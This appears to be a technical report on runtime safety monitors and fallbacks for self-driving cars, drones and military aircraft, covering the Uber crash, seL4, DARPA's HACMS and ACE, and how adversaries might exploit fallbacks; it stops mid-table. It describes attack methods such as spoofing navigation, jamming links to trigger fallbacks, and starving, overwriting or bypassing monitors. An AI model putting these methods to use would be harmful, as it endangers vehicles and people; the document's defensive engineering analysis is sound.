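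An airliner's terrain warning system has the same weakness if it looks up the aircraft's satellite position on a stored map. Suppose an airliner is descending through 6,000 feet over the sea when false signals shift its reported position to a range of 8,000-foot mountains. The system warns the crew to pull up. If they obey every such warning, whoever sends the false signals can make the airliner climb. After repeated false warnings, the crew might reasonably inhibit the system, but then they would lose its protection when approaching an airport among real mountains.

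A better design would let the crew inhibit only the warnings that depend on the map. A radar altimeter does not use satellites, so warnings based on it could stay on, though they give less notice of a steep ridge ahead. The crew would also need a reminder to restore the map-based warnings once the aircraft had a reliable position again.

### Uber's suppressed braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had a human operator who was supposed to intervene if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

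The car's sensors registered the pedestrian about six seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and treated her as a new object each time (IEEE Spectrum, *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward*). It therefore lost track of her path and could not calculate that a collision was likely. According to preliminary findings, the software did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact (KQED, *NTSB Uber Self-Driving Car Had Disabled Emergency Brake System Before Fatal Crash*).

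Even then, the car did not brake. Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. IEEE Spectrum reports that the feature delayed any planned braking for one second while alerting the operator and handing over control. The preliminary report, quoted in *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber’s Fatal Pedestrian Collision*, had said instead that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The report explained the lack of emergency braking similarly, as a way "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The operator took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before the impact and braked only after it.

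Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar could have interfered with Uber's own sensors. The NTSB concluded that disabling the factory warning and braking systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of safety redundancy. Each decision had an understandable reason, but together they left an inattentive or slow operator as the only fallback.

When the braking vehicle from earlier sections is travelling at 20 m/s, an obstacle 1.3 seconds away is 26 metres ahead. If the vehicle brakes immediately at 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. Waiting one second before braking raises the impact speed to about 18 m/s.

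Such a pause is safe only if the designer counts it as part of the system's total delay. The delay then rises from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and the trigger threshold from 48.5 to 78.8 metres. The monitor would therefore trigger much earlier, so a pause intended to reduce false activations could well cause more of them.

### Reducing false activations without helping an enemy

Designers have several better options than a pause, though each creates an opportunity for an enemy or a careless operator.

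More accurate models let the monitor wait longer before intervening. For the braking vehicle, ruling out weak brakes would lower the threshold from 59.1 metres to 48.5. Having more escape routes also allows later intervention. LeClair and colleagues found that a light aircraft with several possible escape paths may not need the hard pull-ups that a fighter uses, which is encouraging because certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. But the removed margin also protected against false data, so at the lower threshold an attacker who adds a few metres to the measured distance can cause a collision that the old margin would have prevented.

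Graded responses start with a mild action, such as an alert or a reduction in speed, and take full control only if the danger grows. This makes false activations less disruptive, as when Collins Aerospace's taxiing system slowed the aircraft instead of stopping it on the runway. An attacker could exploit this by keeping the vehicle at the mild stage, such as making a delivery drone crawl until its battery runs low. Designers should therefore limit how long a mild response may last, and the full response must not depend on an operator answering the alert.

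Context-dependent thresholds, such as NASA's runway rectangles, suppress activations where most have proved false. But an enemy who falsifies the aircraft's position can make it appear to be at a runway that is miles away, and the monitor will then not respond to the hillside in front of it. Requiring a second sign of landing that does not come from satellites, such as lowered landing gear and a low radar altitude, would make this harder, though a pilot could still lower the gear to silence the system.

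LeClair and colleagues require that the pilot be able to disconnect the system immediately, because an erroneous activation could otherwise be fatal. An override that cancels one activation and then expires is safer than a switch that leaves the system off, but an enemy can still cause false activations until the pilot cancels them out of habit.

#### Keeping the mission possible

Operators also switch off systems that keep the vehicle safe but make it fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors in a driving simulator, with 108 runs for each monitor. The vehicle's planner was faulty and skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted the mission's fuel budget.

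| What the monitor checked | Missions completed | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0 |
| Vehicle safety only, using Simplex | 44% | 1.4 |
| Whether the vehicle was breaking a mission rule now | 44% | 30.3 |
| Whether a command would make the vehicle unsafe or the mission impossible | 73% | 5.4 |

The third monitor intervened most but completed no more missions than the others, because it often acted after the mission could no longer succeed. Looking ahead raised the success rate and required far fewer interventions, though still about four times as many as Simplex.

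The faults in this experiment were in the planner's commands, so it did not test whether the fallback ruins missions. But designers could use the same prediction to choose between fallbacks. If a drone could avoid an obstacle by hovering or by turning back, the monitor could pick the one that leaves enough battery to finish the delivery. It should compare only manoeuvres that it has already found safe. Otherwise an attacker who falsifies the battery reading could make it choose a dangerous one.

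### Records that show a system is being switched off

The number of activations is a misleading measure by itself. If it falls from ten a month to two, engineers may have improved the monitor, or pilots may have stopped using it. An operator therefore needs to record:

- **Hours with the system on**, as a share of the hours when it was in working order. If a fleet flies 10,000 hours a month and this share falls from 99% to 90%, the unprotected time has risen from 100 hours to 1,000.
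- **Every override and disconnection**, with the time, the place and whether the system came back on. Overrides within a second of activation suggest habit rather than judgement.
- **Suppressed activations**, meaning those that the monitor would have ordered if a rule had not prevented it. In Uber's car, such a record could have revealed how often the software wanted to brake and did not.
- **Sensor readings and commands around each event**, so that engineers can replay it, as Hook and colleagues did with recorded flights, and determine whether the danger was real.

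Patterns across the fleet can help explain why pilots disconnect the system. If one pilot disconnects it on many routes, the cause is probably habit or distrust. If different pilots disconnect it on the same aircraft, engineers should look for a faulty sensor. If many crews disconnect it in the same area within a few days, somebody may be broadcasting false signals there. Investigators should then compare the recorded positions with radar or inertial data, because a replay that uses only the false positions will make the activations look justified.

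## Protecting the monitor and switch from cyberattack

An intruder in the vehicle's computer may be able to disable the runtime assurance monitor while every display shows it working, whereas a pilot who disconnects the system knows that it is off. The Stuxnet worm did something similar in industrial plants. Mohan and colleagues describe how it replaced the code that controlled certain motors and hid the change, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

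The guarantee still holds when an attacker has taken over the advanced controller, but only if the attacker cannot use it to reach the monitor, the switch or the fallback.

### Why a shared computer breaks the guarantee

In early Simplex systems, the advanced controller, monitor and fallback were all programs running under one operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that such a system is safe only if the monitor and fallback run correctly in every control cycle. Hostile or faulty code on the same computer can prevent this in several ways:

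- **Starving the monitor.** The code uses so much processor time that the monitor runs late. The original Simplex's remedy, a higher priority for the safety software, fails against an attacker who controls the operating system and can change the priorities.
- **Overwriting it.** The code changes the monitor's data in memory. If it changed the braking vehicle's trigger threshold from 48.5 metres to 4.85, the vehicle would hit the lorry before the brakes took hold.
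- **Bypassing it.** The code sends commands straight to the motors, so they never pass through the switch.

### What engineers have to trust

Verifying the monitor's own code is therefore not enough. The guarantee depends on all of these parts:

| Trusted part | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A fault changes a stored number, or a supplier delivers a chip that someone has tampered with. |
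| Operating system | An intruder gains administrator rights and stops the monitor. |
| Monitor | The monitor runs perfectly but does not check the quantity that matters. |
| Switch | A maintenance port gives a second route to the motors. |
| Fallback | The fallback needs a map stored on the computer that the intruder controls. |
| Inputs | The monitor reads sensor values from memory that the advanced controller can change. |
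| Update path | Someone with stolen credentials installs a modified monitor. |

Stuxnet shows how an attack could get past the monitor. In one case, it ran a motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that a Simplex monitor that did not check the motor's frequency would have let these commands through.

They also assume that trusted engineers update the system rarely and never remotely. That assumption has become harder to defend. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Philipp Scholl of the engineering company ABB notes that rules such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now require timely updates throughout a product's life.

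### Separate hardware

System-Level Simplex moves the monitor and fallback to their own processor. Mohan and colleagues used this design in a pendulum experiment, running the advanced controller on an ordinary computer and the monitor, switch and fallback on a separate programmable chip.

The chip also read the sensors and drove the motor. The computer received copies of the readings and could only propose commands, so even an intruder with full administrator rights on it could not control the motor directly. A separate monitor that relied on the compromised computer for sensor readings would have offered much less protection.

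This arrangement is easy to understand, but engineers can add it only to a vehicle that has a place for a switch between the controller and the motors. They must also design the chip correctly and prevent anyone from reprogramming it in operation. According to *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018), System-Level Simplex is also difficult to implement on most commercial multicore chips.

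### A verified kernel: seL4

If the programs have to share a processor, the kernel must keep them apart. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that they have thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, which is small enough to verify.

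A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a "capability", a permission that the kernel stores and checks. Engineers could put the advanced controller and a complete copy of Linux in one partition and the monitor in another. The advanced controller would have a single capability to send proposed commands to the monitor.

The central proof shows that the kernel's code matches its specification. It took 11 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Further proofs cover security properties, of which the most important for runtime assurance is integrity, meaning that a program can change data only if the system's access policy allows it. On some processors, an automatic tool also checks that the compiled kernel matches the verified code, so engineers do not have to trust the compiler.

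The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proofs:

- The hardware works as the model predicts.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- No device writes directly to memory where it should not. A faulty network card could otherwise overwrite the monitor without going through the kernel.

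The proofs also apply only to a single processor core. Protecting memory doesn't stop one program from using so much processor time that others can't run. A newer version of seL4 addresses this by giving each program a time budget. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, leaving 80% of the processor's time for everything else. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, engineers have now proved this version correct on RISC-V processors and are adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm processors.

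The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program with unusually broad permissions crash the seL4 kernel, even in some verified configurations. The proof did not rule out the flaw because it assumed that cache maintenance was correct. Another flaw could give an attacker complete control of the kernel, but only in an unverified configuration. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, to which the AI company Anthropic contributed bug reports.

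### Detecting an intruder by timing

Control programs usually do the same calculation in every cycle, so each cycle takes almost the same time. Mohan and colleagues used this to detect intruders in S3A, their version of System-Level Simplex. Their pendulum controller took about 5 microseconds per cycle, and a separate chip switched to the fallback if the time fell outside 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. The chip also timed the computer's idle periods, so that an intruder could not run code unnoticed between cycles.

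Researchers imitated an intrusion by adding arithmetic to the pendulum's controller, and the chip detected it within 5.7 microseconds. When they instead tried to topple the pendulum as quickly as possible, a monitor that checked only the pendulum's motion took 100 milliseconds to detect the attack.

The experiment did not test a skilled intruder, who could replace part of the program with code that takes the same time to run. The computer also told the chip when each task began and ended, and an intruder might forge those messages. Mohan and colleagues recognise this kind of risk and suggest that the chip could read some of the processor's counters directly. An intruder who evades the timing check still has to get past the ordinary monitor.

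The method suits simple controllers better than learned ones. To make the timing regular enough, the researchers disabled interrupts and turned off one processor core. A neural network on a graphics processor has much less predictable timing, so the permitted range would have to be wide, or the fallback would often take over unnecessarily.

### Restarting from a clean copy

Detection is unnecessary if the computer regularly removes any intruder. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) relies on inertia: even an attacker with complete control needs time to push a vehicle into danger. A restart-based system could work like this:

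1. The computer starts from a clean copy of its software in read-only memory, with its network connections off.
2. The fallback takes the vehicle to a safe state, and the computer calculates how quickly an attacker could make the vehicle unrecoverable.
3. The computer sets a separate timer that no software can postpone, then starts the advanced controller and the network.
4. The timer restarts the computer early enough for the fallback to regain control.

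For the braking vehicle, the threshold formula from the section on safety proofs gives the time available, T:

d = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

Suppose that the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, that a restart takes 0.4 seconds, and that the attacker's last command stays in force during the restart. Leaving out other delays, the limits are:

| Distance to lorry | Time until the vehicle is unrecoverable | Latest time to begin the restart |
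|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 3.36 s | 2.96 s |
| 100 m | 1.95 s | 1.55 s |
| 60 m | 0.69 s | 0.29 s |
| 51.4 m | 0.40 s | Immediately |

The fallback has to keep control at distances below 51.4 metres. A restart removes the intruder but not the flaw that let them in, so they may return after every restart. The vehicle may make little progress, but it stays safe because no intrusion lasts long enough to endanger it.

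The 2018 paper on full system restart achieves this with one inexpensive processor and also covers faults in the operating system. The method is less suitable for vehicles that need constant control. If a hovering drone's motors stopped for 0.4 seconds, it would fall about 0.8 metres. False signals from outside would also persist after a restart.

### HACMS: hacking a helicopter in flight

The best-known test of verified software against attackers is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

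Both aircraft had a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera, and a flight computer, which flew the aircraft. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe what the team changed:

| | Quadcopter | Unmanned Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Security before the work | The testers broke in easily, in several ways | The testers broke in within an hour |
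| Mission computer | seL4, with new communication and security software | seL4, with critical parts rewritten |
| Flight computer | A small verified operating system and new flight software | An unverified commercial operating system, with parts of the flight software rewritten |
| Camera software | Ordinary Linux in its own partition | Ordinary Linux in its own partition |

The team wrote the new software in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. They accepted an unverified operating system on the helicopter's flight computer because only the mission computer had contact with the outside world.

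The professional testers, known as the red team, came from the research firm Draper and the security firm AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). They had the design documents, source code and compiled programs. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that they spent six weeks trying to break into the modified helicopter and failed. The testers then received full administrator rights in the camera's partition, as if they had already broken into it. Even with full control inside the partition, they could not get out of it.

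In February 2017, the helicopter faced attacks in flight, with a safety pilot on board. One attack used a compromised maintenance device to try to spread a virus from the data logger, and another used compromised camera software to try to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and that the pilot never touched the controls.

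DARPA later invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how attackers took over a conventional quadcopter through its camera, replaced its encryption keys and flew it to their own base.

HACMS protected the route by which commands reach the aircraft, but did not check whether the commands were safe. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised operator may order anything, including a crash, so an attacker who stole an operator's identity could do the same. A runtime assurance monitor would block an order to crash, whoever sent it. Using both would therefore protect the aircraft better than using either alone, provided that the armed forces accept a vehicle that sometimes blocks a legitimate order.

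### CASE and later programmes

HACMS relied on experts to decide where to put each protection. DARPA's follow-on programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), developed tools that add protective components to a model of the system and generate the components' code from a formal specification. A filter checks each message, for example by rejecting a waypoint with an impossible latitude. A monitor checks how messages relate to one another, for example by raising an alarm if a planned route enters an area that the operator has excluded.

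Filters address weaknesses in parsing, the step in which a program interprets incoming data. DARPA attributes roughly 80% of the software vulnerabilities in a large public catalogue to parsing. However, filters that check only the format let plausible false values through, as do the range checks in ASTM F3269.

By 2026 the work had spread to more vehicles, though much of it was still at an early stage:

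- DARPA had applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.
- NIO had built seL4 into electric cars, starting with a model launched in 2024.
- Under PROVERS, a DARPA programme to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers, Collins Aerospace (2025) had completed an initial integration of seL4 with its RapidEdge mission software for aircraft.
- The software company Galois had verified an existing network driver, using simplified stand-ins for its calls to seL4.
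- Another company, Trusted Science and Technology, had a proof of concept that ran common robotics software on seL4 for Army ground vehicles.

### Is verified software unhackable?

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by members of the HACMS team, acknowledges that the tools did not provide an overall proof of system security, and that the link between the kernel proofs and the wider security analysis was informal. A team member quoted by McKenna (2017) in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* therefore went too far in claiming proofs that the team's systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

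The helicopter's kernel may not have been a verified version. Its original mission computer had an x86 processor, and Cofer and colleagues mention no replacement. The article on verified software, published after the flight, describes the complete set of proofs as current for only one type of Arm processor. If Boeing kept the x86 processor, the red team's failure is good evidence for the design but not for the proofs.

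A narrower claim is well supported. Verification can remove whole classes of flaw, such as memory errors, from the code it covers. The red team's final report found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed. Other dangers remain:

- **False sensor data.** A counterfeit satellite signal does not need a software flaw to mislead the monitor. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone.
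- **Hardware faults.** Radiation, or deliberate physical interference, can change what a processor does.
- **The supply chain.** Isolation contained the compromised camera software, but it could not contain a compromised processor. The HACMS team also left most of the tool that assembled the final software unverified.
- **Wrong requirements.** Engineers can prove that a drone flies home whenever it loses radio contact, but this does not make flying home safe.

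### Judging a security claim

Anyone assessing a claim that a monitor and switch are secure can ask the following questions.

1. **Which processor and configuration does the proof cover?** Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified.
2. **What exactly did the engineers prove?** A proof that the advanced controller cannot alter the monitor's memory does not establish that the monitor will run on time.
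3. **Who has checked the assumptions?** For seL4, engineers should be able to list every device that can write directly to memory and explain what confines it.
4. **Does every route to the motors pass through the switch?** The answer should include maintenance ports and test equipment.
5. **What could the testers see and attack?** Testers with source code and a foothold inside provide stronger evidence than outsiders. The HACMS assessments concentrated on the parts that the team had re-engineered, so they reveal less about the rest.
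6. **What was off limits?** HACMS excluded radio jamming and stolen operator identities, both of which an enemy might use.
7. **Who can change the software?** If the monitor changes after the proof, engineers have to repeat the affected parts of the proof.
8. **What can an intruder still do from inside a partition?** If the fallback needs the camera to find a landing place, an intruder confined to the camera's partition can still prevent a safe landing.

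## Checking the fallback against an armed opponent

An enemy can defeat a fallback without breaking into the vehicle's computer or falsifying its measurements. Suppose a drone is flying 60 metres above a plain to hide from enemy radar. Its radio link fails, and the fallback climbs to 600 metres, where it is clear of every hill and more likely to regain the link. Over flat ground, a radar at ground level can detect an aircraft at 60 metres from about 32 kilometres away, and one at 600 metres from about 100 kilometres. The drone is now a much easier target, even though the monitor and fallback have worked as intended and it will not hit the ground.

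### Hazards that an enemy controls

Terrain does well on almost every question in the checklist from the section on Auto GCAS. Hazards that an enemy controls do badly:

| Question | Missile | Hostile aircraft | Jammed datalink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the monitor tell where the hazard is? | Only if a sensor detects it in time | Only if a sensor detects it, since it will not transmit its true position | It can detect that the link is down, but not necessarily why |
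| Will the hazard stay still? | No | No | No. The jammer can move, or switch on and off |
| Is it indifferent to what the vehicle does? | No. It steers towards the vehicle | No. Its pilot reacts and plans ahead | No. The enemy chooses when to jam |
| Does one manoeuvre almost always work? | No | No | No. Going home, circling and carrying on suit different situations |
| Do engineers know how the vehicle responds to commands? | Yes, but they may not know how the missile does | Yes, but they may not know how the other aircraft does | Yes |
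| Can engineers measure success? | Yes. The missile misses | Only partly. The vehicle may survive by abandoning its mission | Only partly, for the same reason |
| Will the fallback's data and power survive? | Not if the enemy also jams the radar | Not if the enemy also jams the radar | Not if the fallback needs satellite navigation, which the enemy can jam too |

Some states are still recoverable, because a missile has limited fuel. Suppose a missile averages 900 m/s for 30 seconds and the drone flies at 300 m/s. If the drone is already flying directly away, it can outrun any missile launched from more than (900 − 300) × 30 = 18,000 metres behind it. If it is flying towards the launcher, a 5-g turn to face the other way takes about 20 seconds, and the safe distance rises to about 24,000 metres. The enemy will try to launch from closer than that. To calculate the safe distance in practice,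 engineers would need the real missile's performance, just as they need a physical bound on any other hostile disturbance.

### An obstacle that gives chase

The vehicle in the braking example had to switch 48.5 metres from a parked lorry. Now suppose that the lorry drives towards it at 10 m/s. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates to 20.6 m/s during the 0.3-second delay and then takes 4.12 seconds to stop. The lorry keeps moving for all 4.42 seconds, so the vehicle needs

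48.5 + 10 × 4.42 = 92.7 m

to stop before contact. But at this distance the lorry reaches the vehicle just as it stops. Switching earlier only postpones the collision. If the vehicle switches at 150 metres, it stops with 57.3 metres to spare, and the lorry covers that in less than six seconds.

Braking does not make the vehicle safe from a pursuer at any switching distance, because the pursuer can still reach the stopped vehicle. Driving away might keep the vehicle safe if it is faster than the pursuer and has enough road.

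Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, deal with this by proving a weaker property. Their obstacles may move in any way up to a known maximum speed. The robot has **passive safety** if it never collides while moving, so any collision must involve an obstacle running into it while it is stationary. This definition is sensible on a public road, where it settles who was to blame, but much less useful in a war, because the robot is destroyed whoever is to blame.

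Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves a moving obstacle enough room to brake. The proof requires values for the obstacle's braking power and reaction time. This property helps only if the other driver wants to avoid a collision.

The larger threshold also makes it easy for an opponent to obstruct the vehicle by parking in front of it. If a lorry is standing 20 metres ahead and the monitor can treat it as stationary, the vehicle can approach at up to about 12 m/s. If the monitor must allow for the lorry driving towards the vehicle at 10 m/s, the limit falls to about 5 m/s.

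### Provoking the fallback

An enemy who knows what triggers the fallback can use it to remove a vehicle from the fight. Suppose a drone 200 kilometres from base flies home at 200 m/s whenever it loses its radio link, and its rules do not let it turn round when the link returns. Ten seconds of jamming then keeps it away for at least 33 minutes, the time it needs to fly home and back. The attack uses no ammunition and will work again on the next mission. One jammer may also send several drones home at once.

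The enemy can also use the fallback to make the vehicle predictable. If a cannon shell takes two seconds to arrive, an aircraft that can pull 5 g in any direction could by then be up to 98 metres from its original path, and the gunner has to guess where. But a gunner who has just provoked a fallback that always rolls the aircraft upright and pulls 5 g can predict its position with little guesswork.

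In both cases the monitor may have been right to order the switch, because the link had failed or the aircraft was about to hit something. A better monitor would therefore not solve the problem, although a record of where and when the fallback took over might eventually reveal it.

### The loss of an RQ-170 in Iran

The best-known possible case of a provoked fallback is the loss of an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone, in 2011. The United States lost contact with the drone on 29 November, and Iran later showed film of it intact (Government Executive, *Officials*, 2011). US officials told ABC News that it had been on a CIA mission (Martinez, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*, 2011).

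The two sides disagree about why the drone came down. The Iranian version comes from an unnamed engineer interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He claimed that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's satellite communications link and then spoofed its navigation, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. The News Tribune quotes him as saying, "By putting noise on the communications, you force the bird into autopilot."

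US officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that Iran's claim was "ludicrous". Government Executive reports that officials had found no evidence of hacking, but adds that it was unclear how they would know. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* reports that US experts doubted Iran had the necessary skill but thought none of the technical hurdles impossible. Some American engineers objected that the drone navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which false satellite signals cannot affect directly.

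The account of an unnamed engineer on the side that gained from the story is weak evidence, and US officials had their own reasons to deny it. The drone's good condition is consistent with a controlled landing, but a drone with a navigation fault might also have come down gently. The case therefore does not establish that anyone has provoked a fallback in a real conflict.

It is still a useful test for a new design, because the attack the engineer described would exploit reasonable design choices. A drone has to do something when it loses its link, and flying home on autopilot is an obvious choice. But an enemy who has jammed the link may also be sending false navigation signals. Designers should therefore make the monitor treat a jammed link as a reason to doubt the satellite position, and choose a fallback that works without it.

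### Automatic air collision avoidance

Auto ICAS, the combined collision avoidance system described earlier, grew partly out of the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS). Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, explain how Auto ACAS prevents collisions between friendly fighters:

1. Each aircraft considers up to three escape manoeuvres from a list of nine, and predicts its path for the next 4.5 seconds under each. Seven of the nine change the bank angle by a set amount, or leave it alone, and pull 5 g. Another pushes the nose down, and the last continues whatever the pilot was doing.
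2. The aircraft exchange these predictions over a datalink.
3. Each aircraft scores every combination of manoeuvres by how far apart it would keep them. Four aircraft with three options each have 81 combinations.
4. The program surrounds each chosen path with a cone, which allows for uncertainty. When two cones touch, the aircraft carry out the chosen manoeuvres.

Auto ACAS could also use radar to track an aircraft that did not cooperate, but it had to predict that aircraft's path. If it had only a velocity, it predicted straight flight. An aircraft that instead began a 5-g turn would be about 1,600 feet from the predicted position after 4.5 seconds. Training rules typically keep fighters at least 500 feet apart, and the designers wanted Auto ACAS to act so late that the aircraft would pass within 500 feet of each other. A cone of predicted positions wide enough to cover everything a hostile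 pilot might do would so often overlap with normal flying that it would cause constant nuisance activations.

Some features that are sensible between friendly aircraft could help an enemy. Auto ACAS does not activate when another aircraft is close and approaching slowly, because the two are probably flying in formation, so a hostile pilot might suppress the protection by closing in the same way. The system also takes no action if the cones already overlap when it checks them, in case the aircraft have chosen conflicting manoeuvres. It might therefore not respond to an enemy that the radar first detects at close range.

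The designers did not intend Auto ACAS for encounters with armed opponents. Most of the collisions the U.S. Air Force wanted to prevent had happened in training, and Turner and colleagues state that the system would "not be required for operational missions". The datalink was a weakness even between cooperating aircraft. FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reports that early tests produced 343 successful collision runs from 586 attempts. Turner and colleagues say this first version consistently prevented collisions, but that the datalink sometimes failed and the system could not cope with very rapid changes in the aircraft's relative positions.

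### Learned pilots on the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme tested learned controllers in conditions closer to combat, using the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried Guardrails. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the controllers learned to dogfight in billions of simulations, where they consistently beat human pilots. The simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the controllers flew a real aircraft.

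The X-62A already had a runtime assurance system from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said a trip can be disconcerting because the situation still seems to be getting worse at first, but he also said the trips kept every test no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the trips with letting researchers modify a learned pilot and fly it again within hours.

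The team flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (Defense One, 2024). In the early flights, the learned pilots faced simulated opponents and used simulated weapons (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023 they flew against a human pilot in another F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to attacks. Edwards Air Force Base says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the learned pilot obeyed all the training rules, and Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the safety pilots never had to take over. He declined to say who won because the results were classified.

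These flights are good evidence that a small set of verified limits can make it safe to test an unverified pilot in violent manoeuvres, but not that the fallback would work against an armed opponent. The human opponent was trying to win, but he was also following safety rules and had no wish to cause a collision or take advantage of a safety trip. In a real fight, the aircraft would be especially vulnerable to attack during the seconds in which the system stabilises it. The fallback also ultimately relied on a human pilot in the cockpit, which an uncrewed aircraft doesn't have.

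### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

The U.S. Air Force is now buying such uncrewed aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out broad instructions on their own. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that General Atomics and Anduril received production contracts in June 2026. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile in July, and General Atomics' YFQ-42A did so in November, both at digital targets.

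The software is advancing too. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A general orders and the aircraft's software determined how to carry them out. The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. In Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, the software company Shield AI says its program has flown several CCA in formation and practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range.

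In April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. General Atomics' review traced the cause to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). The assumption that the vehicle model is right failed here without any enemy action. A monitor that used the same wrong figures would have calculated the wrong recoverable set.

In early December, four CCA went to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with other forces, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss its test plans, and it does not appear to have published what the aircraft do when they lose their link or when a monitor rejects a command. It has good reason to keep this secret, but outsiders therefore cannot judge whether an opponent could exploit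 the fallback. An enemy may still learn how the fallback behaves by watching the aircraft or capturing one.

### Choosing what to guarantee

Designers can restrict the guarantee to hazards that are not hostile, such as the ground, the aircraft's structural limits and friendly aircraft, and leave the advanced controller to deal with the enemy. The X-62A's safety trips followed roughly this division. It is the soundest starting point, because engineers can test the guarantee in peacetime and the ground behaves the same way in a war. However, the guarantee then does not cover surviving a fight, and it can interfere with survival. If a pilot dives to escape a missile, the automatic pull-up will come at a height that the enemy may be able to predict. Triggering the pull-up late makes such conflicts rarer but does not eliminate them.

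Keeping several fallbacks makes it harder for an enemy to block them all, but adding fallbacks helps less against an enemy than against terrain. Suppose a drone can break left or right, and either turn fails if an enemy is waiting on that side. If the monitor knows where the enemy is, it can always choose a turn that works. If it does not know, or if the enemy can move after the drone commits to a turn, neither turn is guaranteed and the drone is outside the recoverable set of both. Designers must also verify every extra manoeuvre, and the monitor comes to depend on an accurate picture of the enemy, which a decoy could falsify.

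Randomising the choice removes some of the enemy's advantage. Suppose that the enemy has to aim left or right before the drone turns, with these chances of hitting it:

| | Drone breaks left | Drone breaks right |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aims left | 90% | 10% |
| Enemy aims right | 10% | 60% |

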